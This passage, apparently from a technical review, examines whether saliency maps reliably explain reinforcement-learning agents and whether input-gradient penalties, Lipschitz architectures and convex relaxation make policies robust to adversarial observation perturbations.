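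Atrey and colleagues then tested three claims of their own. They used ToyBox, a version of the Atari games that lets researchers edit the game's state while keeping the screen consistent with its rules. They trained agents with A2C on Breakout and on Amidar, a maze game similar to Pac-Man. For each edited state, they drew a gradient map, a blurring map and a map based on masking whole objects.

- In Breakout, maps often light up around a tunnel through the bricks, which suggests that the agent has learned to aim at tunnels. If so, the bright region should follow the tunnel when the bricks move sideways. It faded when they moved left and grew when they moved right. Moving the ball and paddle to the left as well did not restore it.
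- In Amidar, the displayed score was often as bright as the player's own character. Atrey and colleagues edited the display in four ways, for example by freezing it or making it count down from 3,000. The edits reduced the agent's reward by different amounts, but the brightness of the score barely changed. Changes in reward and in brightness had correlations of only 0.04 to 0.27.
- Amidar's enemies seemed to grow brighter as they approached the player. Measurements over 1,000 frames showed no consistent relation, and moving the enemies closer or further away had almost no effect on their brightness.

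Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are useful for suggesting hypotheses but can't confirm them. They studied two games and one training algorithm, so their experiments show that a plausible interpretation of a saliency map can be wrong, but not how often this happens.

### Wrong maps and wrong readings

Some critics of saliency maps say that the maps misrepresent how the network responds to its input, while others say that people misread accurate maps. The first complaint mostly doesn't apply to the plain gradient, which is by definition the network's response to tiny changes in its input. Greydanus and colleagues acknowledge that gradients have a clear meaning, though they found the gradient maps hard to interpret.

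The Breakout maps may well have been accurate. The network may have responded strongly to bricks in one part of the screen and weakly elsewhere, in which case the mistake was to read this as a sign that the agent knew about tunnels. In Amidar, the maps correctly highlighted the score, since editing it changed how the agent played, but they could not show how the agent used it.

Atrey and colleagues also explain why accurate maps are easy to misread. They separate image changes that also change the state of the game from those that don't. Most saliency maps are made by changing pixels without changing the game state, as adversarial perturbations do. Such a map shows what an attacker could do by altering the observation, but whether the agent aims at tunnels is a question about changes in the game.

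A noisy gradient map can also be accurate. In *Are Gradient-based Saliency Maps Useful in Deep Reinforcement Learning?*, Rosynski, Kirchner and Valdenegro-Toro (2020) compared six gradient-based methods on agents that play Breakout and Seaquest. They considered plain gradients poorly suited to debugging because the maps were so noisy. Guided backpropagation gave the clearest results and highlighted the same features in most frames of a video. It discards negative signals as the derivative passes back through each ReLU unit.

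Rosynski and colleagues judged the maps by eye, but the maps still helped reveal two programming errors in the value branch of a network that was scoring over 3,000 points in Seaquest. They also suggested that another agent stayed at one depth and ignored most fish elsewhere. However, once the method discards part of the signal, the resulting map is no longer the derivative of the network, and it can look cleaner than the plain gradient even though the policy is exactly as sensitive as before.

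Removing the faint speckle from a gradient map can hide most of what an $\ell_\infty$ attack exploits. Suppose that the 100 entries of an Atari observation that cover the ball and paddle have derivatives of size 1, and the other 28,124 have derivatives of size 0.01. The background looks almost black on a map scaled to its brightest pixel. Yet an $\ell_\infty$ attack lowers the margin by $\epsilon(100 + 281)$, and 74% of this comes from the background. Under an $\ell_2$ budget, the background contributes less than 3%, so the cleaned map would be a fair guide to what the attack exploits.

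### Testing whether a map reflects the network

The first complaint applies to many perturbation-based maps. *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* (Huber, Limmer and André, 2021) tested five such methods on DQN agents for four games, using 1,000 observations from each game.

Huber and colleagues first ran a sanity check that Adebayo and colleagues had devised for image classifiers, which replaces the trained weights with random ones, layer by layer, starting at the output. A saliency map that explains the trained network should then change a great deal. The blurring map of Greydanus and colleagues changed relatively little when the output layer became random, although this layer has the most direct effect on the agent's choice. Huber and colleagues traced the problem to the map's formula, which adds up changes in the outputs for all actions. When they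 measured only the change in the chosen action's output, the map depended much more on the trained weights.

In the other test, they hid the whole observation, using either black or random values, and uncovered it 84 pixels at a time, starting with the brightest pixels on the map. If those are the pixels that matter, the output for the chosen action should recover quickly, giving a large area under the curve. The table shows the areas when the output is the chosen action's advantage. The SARFA maps here come from covering parts of the screen in black.

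| Game | Hidden with black: SARFA | Hidden with black: random map | Hidden with random values: SARFA | Hidden with random values: random map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pac-Man | 1.70 | 0.06 | −0.74 | −0.22 |
| Breakout | 0.53 | 0.07 | −0.92 | −0.76 |
| Frostbite | 1.22 | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Space Invaders | 0.59 | 0.13 | 0.79 | 0.89 |

SARFA did better than a random map in every game when the hidden pixels were replaced with black, and worse in every game when they were replaced with random values. When Huber and colleagues switched SARFA's own perturbation from black patches to blurring, it did well with random values but fell to about the level of the random map with black. Results varied widely between observations, so the small differences in the last two columns mean little, but the results clearly depend on the type of alteration. A perturbation-based map measures sensitivity to one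 particular alteration, and an attacker can use a different one.

No method did best throughout. SARFA was generally strongest for the advantage, but covering patches and measuring the drop in $Q$ worked better for the state value. The benchmark did not include gradient maps.

### When the map changes but the action doesn't

Even an accurate map is a poor basis for an explanation if it changes completely between two observations that look the same. In *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017) showed that perturbations people can't see can greatly change an image classifier's map without changing the predicted label. The attack worked on several widely used attribution methods, including integrated gradients. According to Sarpong and Commey, later work showed that an attacker can produce arbitrary maps with almost no change in the prediction.

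The reason is that the output and its gradient respond to a perturbation in different ways. For a smooth margin with gradient $g$ and matrix of second derivatives $H$,

$$m(s+\eta) \approx m(s) + \sum_i g_i\eta_i, \qquad \nabla m(s+\eta) \approx g + H\eta.$$

An ordinary attack moves the observation against $g$ to lower the margin. An attack on the explanation moves it at right angles to $g$, which keeps the margin nearly constant, and in a direction that makes $H\eta$ large. An Atari observation has 28,223 independent directions at right angles to $g$. *Seven Myths in Machine Learning Research* (2019) describes an ordinary attack as crossing the decision boundary and an attack on the explanation as moving along the boundary's contour. In a ReLU network, the perturbation changes the attribution map by switching units on or off rather than through $H$.

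For example, suppose the margin is $m(s) = s_1 + 500\,s_2 s_3$. At $s = (1,0,0)$, the margin is 1 and the gradient is $(1,0,0)$, so the map shows only feature 1. Raising $s_2$ to 0.01 leaves the margin at 1 but changes the gradient to $(1,0,5)$, which makes feature 3 the brightest.

The same example shows that an unstable map can be a sign that the policy is easier to attack than its gradient suggests. Based on the gradient at $(1,0,0)$, an $\ell_\infty$ attacker would need a budget of 1 to bring the margin to zero, but an attacker who lowers $s_1$, raises $s_2$ and lowers $s_3$ together needs only 0.044. The curvature that makes the explanation easy to manipulate also makes the required budget about 23 times smaller.

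This argument does not depend on labels, so it applies equally to a policy's action margin. However, Ghorbani and colleagues experimented only on image classifiers.

### Why logit gradients are partly arbitrary

A policy that outputs probabilities through a softmax has a further problem. Adding the same function $c(s)$ to every logit leaves all the probabilities unchanged:

$$\frac{e^{f_a(s)+c(s)}}{\sum_b e^{f_b(s)+c(s)}} = \frac{e^{f_a(s)}}{\sum_b e^{f_b(s)}}.$$

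But the gradient of each logit changes from $\nabla f_a$ to $\nabla f_a + \nabla c$. Two networks can therefore choose actions with identical probabilities at every observation and have completely different logit maps. If training depends only on the probabilities, it does not favour one $c$ over another. The blurring score of Greydanus and colleagues has the same weakness.

The gradient of the margin avoids the problem because $c$ cancels when one logit is subtracted from another. *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability* (Etmann, Lunz and colleagues, 2019) likewise notes that a classifier's decision depends on the differences between scores, and that the individual scores may carry no information about it. In a DQN, training fixes the overall level of the outputs because each one has to predict a return, but the margin is still better for explaining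 an action.

This freedom also makes it risky to judge a map by its looks. *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju, 2023) describes earlier work by Srinivas and Fleuret that traced the visual quality of gradient maps to an implicit model of the data inside the classifier. On that account, a logit map can show a recognisable object because the network has learned what typical images look like, even if the object doesn't determine the output.

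### Robust image classifiers have clearer gradients

Despite these problems, the link between robustness and clear maps is well established in image classifiers. The gradient maps of an ordinary classifier look like random noise, while those of a robust classifier show the outline of the object. Researchers call the second kind perceptually aligned gradients. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020), a review of adversarial robustness, reports that they appear with several methods of robust training, not only adversarial training.

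Etmann and colleagues tried to explain the link by measuring how closely the gradient matches the image itself. They define the alignment of an input $x$ with the gradient $g$ of the classifier's score as

$$\alpha(x) = \frac{\left|\sum_i x_i g_i\right|}{\lVert g \rVert_2}.$$

The numerator of the alignment is the absolute value of the sum of the gradient-times-input scores. For a linear classifier with two classes and no constant term, this sum is the classifier's score, so the alignment equals the distance to the decision boundary. That distance is the smallest $\ell_2$ perturbation that changes the label, so robustness and alignment are the same in this case.

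Adding a constant term to a linear model can make its alignment differ from the size of the smallest perturbation that changes the action. In the earlier example with four sensor readings, the alignment is 1.04/2.27, or 0.46, but an $\ell_2$ perturbation of 0.37 is enough to change the action. A deep ReLU network behaves like a linear model whose constant term changes from region to region, so the gap can vary from one image to the next.

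Etmann and colleagues tested this relation by training series of classifiers for handwritten digits and for ImageNet photographs, with increasing penalties on the input gradient. In both series, median alignment rose with median robustness, so more robust networks generally had clearer maps, though for digits the alignment eventually levelled off. Alignment and robustness were also highly correlated across individual digits, but not visibly correlated across individual photographs, so a photograph's alignment was a poor guide to how easy it was to attack.

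Alignment is also an imperfect measure of clarity, as Etmann and colleagues acknowledge, because it depends on how the input is represented. If each of the four sensors reported one minus its reading, and the policy's weights were adjusted to give the same margin, the policy would be exactly as robust but its alignment would drop from 0.46 to 0.11. On an Atari screen, gradients on the black background increase the denominator of alignment but not its numerator, so a policy that correctly responds to empty space scores lower.

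### Robustness to unnatural changes

Srinivas and colleagues offer a more general explanation. Only a tiny fraction of possible pixel arrays look like natural images, and these lie close to a much lower-dimensional surface called the data manifold. A small change to an image can be split into a part along the manifold, which leads to another natural image, and a part pointing away from the manifold.

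For a small random perturbation $u$ with spread $\sigma$ in every direction, the output changes by about $\sum_i g_i u_i$. The average squared change is $\sigma^2 \lVert g \rVert_2^2$ in total, and $\sigma^2 \lVert g_{\text{off}} \rVert_2^2$ if the perturbation contains only the part that points off the manifold. Here $g_{\text{off}}$ is the corresponding part of the gradient. The ratio

$$\frac{\lVert g_{\text{off}} \rVert_2^2}{\lVert g \rVert_2^2}$$

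therefore measures two things at once. When it is small, the model is much less sensitive to unnatural changes than to natural ones, and its gradient points almost entirely along the manifold. Such a gradient resembles a natural change to the image, which is why people find it meaningful.

Robust training can reduce sensitivity to unnatural changes without targeting them. A penalty on the gradient's size, for instance, applies equally in all directions. But the classifier needs some sensitivity along the manifold to tell the classes apart, and none off it, where there are no training images. The penalty can therefore remove the off-manifold part of the gradient with little loss of accuracy.

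Srinivas and colleagues tested this on small photographs with three kinds of robust training. They estimated the manifold with an autoencoder, a network that compresses images and reconstructs them. To measure how natural a gradient looked, they compared it with the output of a diffusion model, an image generator that learns which changes make a noisy image more realistic. As they strengthened the robust training, the classifiers passed through three regimes:

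| Regime | Sensitivity off the manifold | Sensitivity on the manifold | Accuracy | Gradient maps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak robustness | High | Normal | High | Noisy |
| Bayes-aligned robustness | Low | Normal | High | Clear |
| Excessive robustness | Low | Low | Falls steeply | Less clear again |

The middle regime is named after the Bayes-optimal classifier, the best possible one for a given distribution of images. Srinivas and colleagues prove that its gradients highlight only the parts of the image that carry information about the label. They support the claim that robust training leads to this regime with experiments, not a proof. They also warn that if the background carries information about the label, even the best classifier's gradients will highlight it.

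Some evidence suggests that the link also works in the other direction. Srinivas and colleagues report that Ganz, Kawar and Elad made classifiers more robust by training them to have gradients that align with human perception. Etmann and colleagues suggest a penalty that would increase alignment directly, but point out that testing it is difficult because the penalty also shrinks the gradient, which could improve robustness by itself.

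### How much of this applies to policies

The identity between off-manifold robustness and on-manifold gradients holds for any differentiable function, including a policy's action margin. Atari screens fit the idea of a manifold well because the emulator renders each frame from a small number of variables, so the game could never produce nearly all of the possible arrays of pixels. An agent that observes only eight sensor readings may encounter variation in most directions, which would leave robust training less off-manifold gradient to remove.

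The rest of the explanation carries over less easily to policies. An agent's actions shape its training data, so equally good policies may rely on different features, and there is no single ideal gradient for robust training to approach. A policy can also be insensitive to unnatural speckle but still react to a well-drawn false ball, which produces a frame close to one the game could generate.

*Investigating Vulnerabilities of Deep Neural Policies* (Korkmaz, 2021) gives the closest evidence on how robust training changes a policy's sensitivities. It compares ordinary DQN-type agents with agents trained to withstand perturbed observations by the method from the 2020 paper that introduced the state-adversarial Markov decision process.

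Korkmaz computed the smallest perturbations that changed the agents' actions in RoadRunner, BankHeist and Freeway, and measured how quickly they varied across the screen. The perturbations for the robust agents had less fine speckle and more gradual variation. This is indirect evidence that the robust agents' gradient maps are smoother too, since smoother $\ell_2$ perturbations imply smoother gradient maps if the margin is nearly linear over such a small distance.

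A smoother map may still highlight the wrong pixels. Korkmaz also blackened one pixel at a time and recorded how much $Q$ the agent would lose if this changed its action. The table expresses Korkmaz's measure of sparsity as an equivalent number of pixels, out of the 7,056 in each map. This is the number of pixels that would give the same sparsity if they were all equally vulnerable and the rest were not vulnerable at all.

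| Game | Ordinary agent | Robust agent |
|---|---|---|
| Freeway | 2,887 | 419 |
| BankHeist | 1,475 | 24 |
| RoadRunner | 1,099 | 128 |
| Pong | 2,480 | 4 |

Robust training concentrated the vulnerability on far fewer pixels in every game, but these pixels did not correspond more closely to what matters in the game. In Freeway, the ordinary agent was vulnerable along the path where it moves, while the robust agent's map showed a regular grid. In RoadRunner, the ordinary agent was vulnerable in a part of the screen that it can't visit, and the robust agent was vulnerable along a single column. Korkmaz hypothesizes that robust training separates a policy's vulnerabilities from the features relevant to good play. The locations were compared by visually inspecting a few maps, but the comparison suggests that the results from classifiers don't simply extend to policies.

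Two later studies also found new weaknesses after robust training. *Understanding and Diagnosing Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Korkmaz, 2024) reports that the unstable directions of robust Atari policies fluctuate far more over time than those of ordinary policies. If so, an attribution map for one frame may be less applicable to the next. *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness* (2023) found that robustly trained policies were more fragile than ordinary ones to changes chosen without reference to the policy.

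*ARB4WM* (Zhang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark that allows a small comparison of robustness and saliency across agents. The researchers attacked four agents based on Dreamer, which learns a model of its environment and trains its policy on imagined sequences of events. R2-Dreamer was the most robust on average over 20 control tasks, and Dreamer-Pro the least. The researchers then made saliency maps for one frame of one task, in which a simulated arm has to reach a target, by covering patches of the image and measuring how the action changed.

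| Agent | Saliency on the target, no attack | Saliency on the target, under attack | Distance of saliency's centre from target, no attack | Distance under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R2-Dreamer (most robust) | 3.0% | 1.8% | 12.2 pixels | 14.1 pixels |
| Dreamer | 3.4% | 2.1% | 15.3 pixels | 14.3 pixels |
| Dreamer-InfoNCE | 3.5% | 2.5% | 14.6 pixels | 13.4 pixels |
| Dreamer-Pro (least robust) | 3.7% | 2.8% | 10.9 pixels | 13.7 pixels |

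Zhang, Tan and colleagues describe R2-Dreamer's maps as consistent with its robustness, because several of them still show sensitivity near the arm and target under attack. But the most robust agent placed the least saliency on the target, with and without an attack, which suggests the opposite. Four agents and a single frame are weak evidence for either interpretation. The agents also differ in how they learn to represent images, not in whether they had robust training.

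The most encouraging result for attributions comes from averaging many maps. In *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025) trained ten agents with each of four algorithms on Breakout and added up the saliency on each type of object over a fixed set of observations. DQN and its variant QR-DQN placed about 60% of their saliency on the bricks, compared with about 20% for A2C and PPO. When the bricks were recoloured, DQN and QR-DQN lost nearly all their reward, while A2C and PPO played about as well as before. Recolouring the score and the wall had no measurable effect on any of them. Gradient maps, SmoothGrad and blurring reproduced the difference in saliency.

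Here the maps matched a real weakness, which the researchers confirmed by changing the game's appearance, much as Atrey and colleagues recommend. But a colour change is large and visible, and no one optimised it against the policy. The result shows that averaged maps can reveal which objects a policy depends on, but it remains unclear whether they also indicate how well the policy would withstand a small adversarial perturbation.

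No published study appears to have tested directly whether a policy's gradient maps become clearer as it becomes more robust. Such a test would require training agents for the same game with increasing amounts of robust training, measuring how much of the margin's gradient falls on objects that matter, and editing the game to check that those objects drive the agent's choices. The nearest work, *Policy Distillation with Selective Input Gradient Regularization for Efficient Interpretability* (2022), instead trained policies to have clearer gradient maps and found that they also became more robust.

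## Does penalising input gradients make a policy robust?

A policy is easy to attack at an observation where its action margin is small or its input gradient is large. Input-gradient regularisation adds a term to the training loss that penalises large input gradients. Since robust classifiers tend to have clearer saliency maps, the penalty might also make a policy easier to explain.

### The penalty on image classifiers

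Ross and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, trained image classifiers to minimise

$$J(\theta,x,y) + \lambda \lVert \nabla_x J(\theta,x,y) \rVert_2^2,$$

where $J$ is the usual loss and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. By the dual-norm result, a small penalty term means that, to first order, small $\ell_2$ perturbations barely affect the loss. The program has to backpropagate twice, once to compute the input gradient and again to find how each weight affects it. Drucker and Le Cun introduced this "double backpropagation" in the early 1990s to help networks generalise.

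Ross and Doshi-Velez tested the penalty on handwritten digits, house numbers and printed letters. The regularised classifiers withstood FGSM perturbations computed on other networks better than undefended classifiers did. They also generally beat adversarially trained classifiers once $\epsilon$ exceeded 0.3, the strength used in the adversarial training. The regularised classifiers still seemed vulnerable to perturbations computed from their own gradients, and these perturbations fooled all the other classifiers too.

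The regularised classifiers' gradient maps were smoother and made more intuitive sense, though Ross and Doshi-Velez judged this by eye. They also ran a pilot study in which 11 people labelled images that had fooled a classifier. People chose the attacker's target label for 2% of the digits that JSMA had altered to fool an ordinary classifier, and for 16.4% of those it had altered to fool a regularised one. This suggests that the attack more often had to change what the digit looked like to fool a regularised classifier.

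Later assessments were less favourable. *Scaleable input gradient regularization for adversarial robustness* (2019) describes the experimental evidence as mixed and says the penalty had not yet matched adversarial training with multi-step attacks.

### Training a policy to have clean saliency maps

The most direct test on reinforcement learning agents is in *Policy Distillation with Selective Input Gradient Regularization for Efficient Interpretability*, by Xing, Nagata and colleagues. Their method, DIGR, trains a new policy $\pi_\theta$ to act like an already trained policy $\pi_t$ but with a cleaner gradient map. The blurring maps of $\pi_t$ determine where the gradient of $\pi_\theta$ should be small.

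The gradient map of the new policy and the blurring map of the original policy are

$$M^g_i = \frac{g_i}{\max_j g_j}, \quad g_i = \left| \sum_a \pi_\theta(a|s)\, \frac{\partial \pi_\theta(a|s)}{\partial s_i} \right|,$$

$$M^p_i = \frac{f_i}{\max_j f_j}, \quad f_i = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_t(\cdot|s)\,\Vert\,\pi_t(\cdot|s^{(i)})\big),$$

where $s^{(i)}$ is the observation with a blur centred on feature $i$. Training then minimises

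$$\mathbb{E}\left[ \frac1N \sum_{i:\, M^p_i \le \tau} M^g_i \right] + \alpha\, \mathbb{E}\Big[ D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_t(\cdot|s)\,\Vert\,\pi_\theta(\cdot|s)\big) \Big].$$

The first term penalises gradient saliency only at features whose blurring score is at most $\tau = 0.1$. The second term is policy distillation, which trains one policy to reproduce another's action probabilities. This keeps the new policy from losing its skill as its gradients change.

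The sum inside the gradient score is half the derivative of $\sum_a \pi_\theta(a|s)^2$, so the score measures how a feature changes the concentration of the action probabilities. With two actions, the normalised map is the same as the map of the action margin, but with more actions it can miss a feature that matters. In the earlier three-action example, with probabilities of 0.45, 0.45 and 0.1, feature X moves probability between the two most likely actions. Their contributions cancel, so X scores zero even though it determines which of the two the policy prefers.

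Xing and colleagues tested DIGR on three tasks:

- Red-Fetch-Green, in the grid world MiniGrid, where a red agent must pick up a green object and leave a blue and a yellow one alone.
- The Atari game Breakout.
- Highway driving in the simulator CARLA, where the agent must avoid collisions.

In all three, the new policy performed about as well as the original. The team measured map quality on 10,000 observations from Red-Fetch-Green, counting the agent and the green object as important and empty tiles as unimportant. The AUC in the table is the chance that a randomly chosen important feature scores higher than a randomly chosen unimportant one.

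| Map | Policy | Saliency on important features | Saliency on empty tiles | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | Original | 56.0 | 278.1 | 0.840 |
| Integrated gradients | Original | 67.8 | 232.1 | 0.900 |
| SARFA | Original | 58.4 | 42.2 | 0.895 |
| Blurring | Original | 86.1 | 77.8 | 0.989 |
| Guided backpropagation | Original | 82.8 | 35.7 | 0.993 |
| Plain gradient | DIGR | 72.5 | 0.0 | 0.997 |

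Blurring and guided backpropagation came close to DIGR's AUC without retraining. DIGR's advantage is that its map is a true gradient and takes one backward pass. In CARLA, a blurring map took 0.97 seconds to compute and a gradient map took 0.0021 seconds. The car's camera takes a picture every 0.05 seconds, so a blurring map arrives about 19 frames late. DIGR still needs blurring maps for training, but only for 1,000 to 10,000 stored observations.

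The team then attacked the Red-Fetch-Green and CARLA policies, but not the Breakout ones, with FGSM, PGD, MAD and FGSM with momentum. DIGR policies kept much more of their reward than the originals under all four attacks. Policies trained with distillation alone were only slightly more robust than the originals, so most of the gain came from the gradient penalty.

### The placement and size of the gradient

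DIGR divides each gradient map by its largest value, so multiplying every derivative by ten does not change the penalty. The penalty therefore controls how the gradient is distributed across the input, but not its overall size.

A change that lowers the penalty can even make a policy easier to attack. In the earlier policy with four sensor readings and weights $(2, -1, 0.4, -0.1)$, a penalty on features 2 to 4 would apply to normalised scores of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.05. Raising the weight of feature 1 from 2 to 20 cuts all three scores to a tenth. If the constant term changes to keep the margin at 0.84, the $\ell_\infty$ budget needed to flip the action falls from 0.24 to 0.039. The distillation term discourages such a change wherever feature 1 varies between the agent's observations, but only indirectly.

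DIGR could still improve robustness by removing many small gradients, like those that formed the faint background in the earlier Atari illustration. That background mattered a great deal under $\ell_\infty$ and very little under $\ell_2$, so if DIGR works this way, it should help much more against $\ell_\infty$ attacks than $\ell_2$ attacks.

Noack, Ahern and colleagues (2019), in *An Empirical Study on the Relation between Network Interpretability and Adversarial Robustness*, separated the direction of the input gradient from its length in image classifiers. One term in their loss rewards the gradient for pointing in the same direction as a SmoothGrad saliency map, and another penalises its length. The table shows results on small photographs under PGD attack with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 4/255.

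| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.0% | 0.7% |
| Size penalty on all outputs, no target map | 85.4% | 32.3% |
| Size penalty and maps from an ordinary classifier | 84.4% | 28.0% |
| Size penalty and randomly shuffled maps | 85.7% | 29.2% |
| Size penalty and maps from a robust classifier | 85.7% | 46.6% |
| Adversarial training | 90.3% | 59.4% |

Target maps helped only when they came from an adversarially trained classifier. Maps from an ordinary classifier did no better than shuffled ones, and a simple penalty on gradient size beat both. These results make DIGR's gains more surprising, because it takes its maps from an ordinary policy and has no size penalty. But the comparison is loose, since DIGR uses blurring-based maps and only suppresses gradients outside the important regions, without requiring a particular pattern inside them.

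### Gradient masking

Another possible explanation for DIGR's results is gradient masking, in which a defence makes gradients useless to an attacker but leaves the harmful perturbations in place. Simply scaling up a network's logits can cause it. With two possible outputs and a margin $m$ in favour of the correct one, which has probability $p$, the gradient of the loss is $-(1-p)\nabla m$. Suppose that the margin is 1 and its gradient has length 1:

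| | Original logits | Logits multiplied by 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Margin | 1 | 10 |
| Length of the margin's gradient | 1 | 10 |
| Probability of the correct output | 0.73 | 0.99995 |
| Length of the loss gradient | 0.27 | 0.00045 |
| Estimated $\ell_2$ perturbation needed to flip the choice | 1 | 1 |

Every decision stays the same, and so does the smallest harmful perturbation, but the gradient that FGSM uses has almost disappeared.

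This happened in Ross and Doshi-Velez's experiments with classifiers trained by defensive distillation, which divides the logits by a large number during training but not afterwards. On two of the three datasets, the distilled classifiers' gradients became so small that the computer rounded them to zero, so FGSM left the images unchanged. The classifiers looked robust until the attack used perturbations from another network. Classifiers trained with the gradient penalty did not show this pattern, since they gave incorrect labels higher probabilities than ordinary classifiers did.

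Masking has misled many researchers. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) examined nine defences from one machine-learning conference and found that seven relied on a form of masking. It then presented adaptive attacks, which are designed with full knowledge of the defence, to get around each form.

All four attacks on DIGR follow gradients of the policy under attack, so they can't rule masking out. DIGR's maps showed no measurable saliency on empty tiles. A policy that ignores the tiles would have such a map, but so would a policy that is flat for tiny changes to the tiles and steep for larger ones. Three further tests would help to tell these apart:

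- **Transferred attacks.** The tester computes perturbations on the original policy and applies them to the DIGR policy. According to *Defense Through Diverse Directions* (2020), a strong sign of masking is that black-box attacks succeed where white-box attacks fail.
- **Gradient-free attacks.** The genetic search of Qu and colleagues needs only the policy's action probabilities.
- **Learned attacks.** SA-RL doesn't need the victim's gradients, but it would struggle with CARLA's 49,152 input numbers. PA-AD copes better with large inputs, but its actor follows the victim's gradients, so masking could defeat it too.

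Passing these tests would make masking less likely but wouldn't rule it out. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) warn in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that researchers have come to treat a list of five common signs of masking as a sufficient test, although some cases of masking don't show them.

### Penalties on overall sensitivity

Other methods penalise the size of the policy's Jacobian. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *RobustVLA*, used such a penalty while fine-tuning a vision-language-action model by reinforcement learning. They motivate it with a bound on how far the policy's return falls short of an expert's:

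$$\mathbb{E}\big[J(\pi^*) - J(\pi)\big] \le \mathcal{O}\big(H L_r L_f^H\big)\,\big(\epsilon_{\text{offline}} + \Lambda \epsilon_s\big).$$

Here $J(\pi)$ is the expected return, $H$ is the number of steps, and $L_r$ and $L_f$ limit how sharply the reward and the next state can change. The bound also depends on $\epsilon_{\text{offline}}$, the starting policy's distance from the expert; $\Lambda$, the largest Jacobian norm; and $\epsilon_s$, the size of the observation noise. Lowering $\Lambda$ tightens the bound, but the factor in front can be very large. With $L_f = 1.1$ and 100 steps, $L_f^H$ is about 13,800.

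The penalty itself is

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\min\big\{\lVert \nabla_s \log \pi_\theta(a|s) \rVert_2^2,\; G_{\max}\big\}\Big].$$

If the policy samples actions from a Gaussian with mean $\mu(s)$ and fixed spread $\sigma$, the squared norm averages $\lVert \nabla_s \mu \rVert_F^2/\sigma^2$ over sampled actions. The Frobenius norm $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of all squared entries. The penalty covers the whole Jacobian on average, but if $\sigma$ can change during training, training can also lower the penalty by making actions more random. The cap $G_{\max}$ prevents very large penalties, but above it the penalty is constant, so it does not reduce the gradient at the observations where the policy is most sensitive.

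RobustVLA also penalises abrupt changes in the policy between updates. One version adds a curriculum that raises the training noise as the robot succeeds more often. The table compares RobustVLA's success rates on the LIBERO tasks with those of RIPT-VLA, which uses reinforcement learning without these penalties.

| Test | RIPT-VLA | RobustVLA | RobustVLA with curriculum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five kinds of image change | 80.8% | 82.5% | 82.2% |
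| Action noise | 50.5% | 54.8% | 54.7% |
| Image rotation and action noise | 78.2% | 78.7% | 82.1% |

The gain on changed images is less than two percentage points. The changes were shifts, rotations, altered colours, and covered or erased regions, and nobody optimised them against the policy. The results are therefore weak evidence about resistance to an adversary. They are also weak evidence about the slope at a single observation, because rotating an image changes many pixels by large amounts.

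Xie, Karol and Hodgins (2026), in *Learning Smooth Time-Varying Linear Policies with an Action Jacobian Penalty*, penalise the squared Frobenius norm of the action's Jacobian directly. Their aim is to stop simulated characters and robots from jittering, and they did not test attacks. With an ordinary network, the penalty made each training iteration about 1.5 times slower. They removed most of that cost by having the network output a matrix $K_t$ and a vector $k_t$ from the reference motion alone, and computing the action as

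$$a_t = K_t s_t + k_t + \hat a_t,$$

where $\hat a_t$ comes from the reference motion. The Jacobian with respect to the character's state $s_t$ is then simply $K_t$. This design has a useful side effect for robustness. Since the action is linear in $s_t$, the slope is the same everywhere, and an $\ell_2$ perturbation of length $\epsilon$ can never move the action by more than $\epsilon\lVert K_t\rVert_F$.

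Most penalties average over training data, but an attacker can wait for the worst observation. In *Redesigning Regularization for Effective Policy Smoothing*, Kobayashi and Yamanaka (2026) identify this averaging as one reason an earlier smoothing method often failed. The method kept smoothing the policy at observations where it was already smooth and did too little where it was least smooth. Their revised loss gives the worst cases more weight.

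### Policy networks with a built-in limit

A network's architecture can also limit its sensitivity. A function is 1-Lipschitz under $\ell_\infty$ if changing every input by at most $\epsilon$ never changes any output by more than $\epsilon$. Nie, Ji and colleagues (2024), in *Improve Robustness of Reinforcement Learning against Observation Perturbations*, built policies called SortRL from such networks. Each unit computes

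$$x_k^{\text{new}} = \sum_i (1-\rho)\rho^{\,i-1}\, \big|x + b_k\big|_{[i]},$$

where $|\cdot|_{[i]}$ is the $i$-th largest absolute value and $\rho$ is a constant from 0 up to but not including 1. Training adjusts only the offsets $b_k$. If every input moves by at most $\epsilon$, so does every absolute value, and so does every entry of the sorted list. The weights are positive and sum to at most 1, so the output also moves by at most $\epsilon$. The same argument applies to every layer.

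An attacker can therefore lower the chosen action's score and raise a rival's by at most $\epsilon$ each. If the action margin exceeds $2\epsilon$, no perturbation within the budget can change the action. For a budget of 5/255, the margin must exceed 0.039. An ordinary network could reach any margin by scaling up its logits, but this network can't, because scaling would break the limit.

This guarantee doesn't depend on any attack, so gradient masking can't produce it. Nie and colleagues trained SortRL to copy an ordinary policy's actions while keeping the margin large. On four Atari games, at a budget of 1/255, the guarantee covered between 99.69% and 100% of the agent's actions.

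### The worst change within a budget

The input gradient describes the effect of tiny changes to the input, but an attacker can make changes as large as the budget allows. For the earlier margin $m(s) = s_1 + 500\,s_2s_3$ at $(1,0,0)$, the budget needed to flip the action was therefore about 23 times smaller than the estimate from the gradient.

Three widely used regularisers instead control the network's outputs for every perturbation within the budget. They use convex relaxation, which computes guaranteed upper and lower limits on those outputs. Its simplest form passes intervals through the network. In the example, $s_2$ and $s_3$ lie between $-\epsilon$ and $\epsilon$, so their product lies between $-\epsilon^2$ and $\epsilon^2$, and the margin is at least $1 - \epsilon - 500\epsilon^2$. This bound is exact here, but in larger networks the limits are usually too wide, because the calculation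 doesn't account for how different parts of the network vary together.

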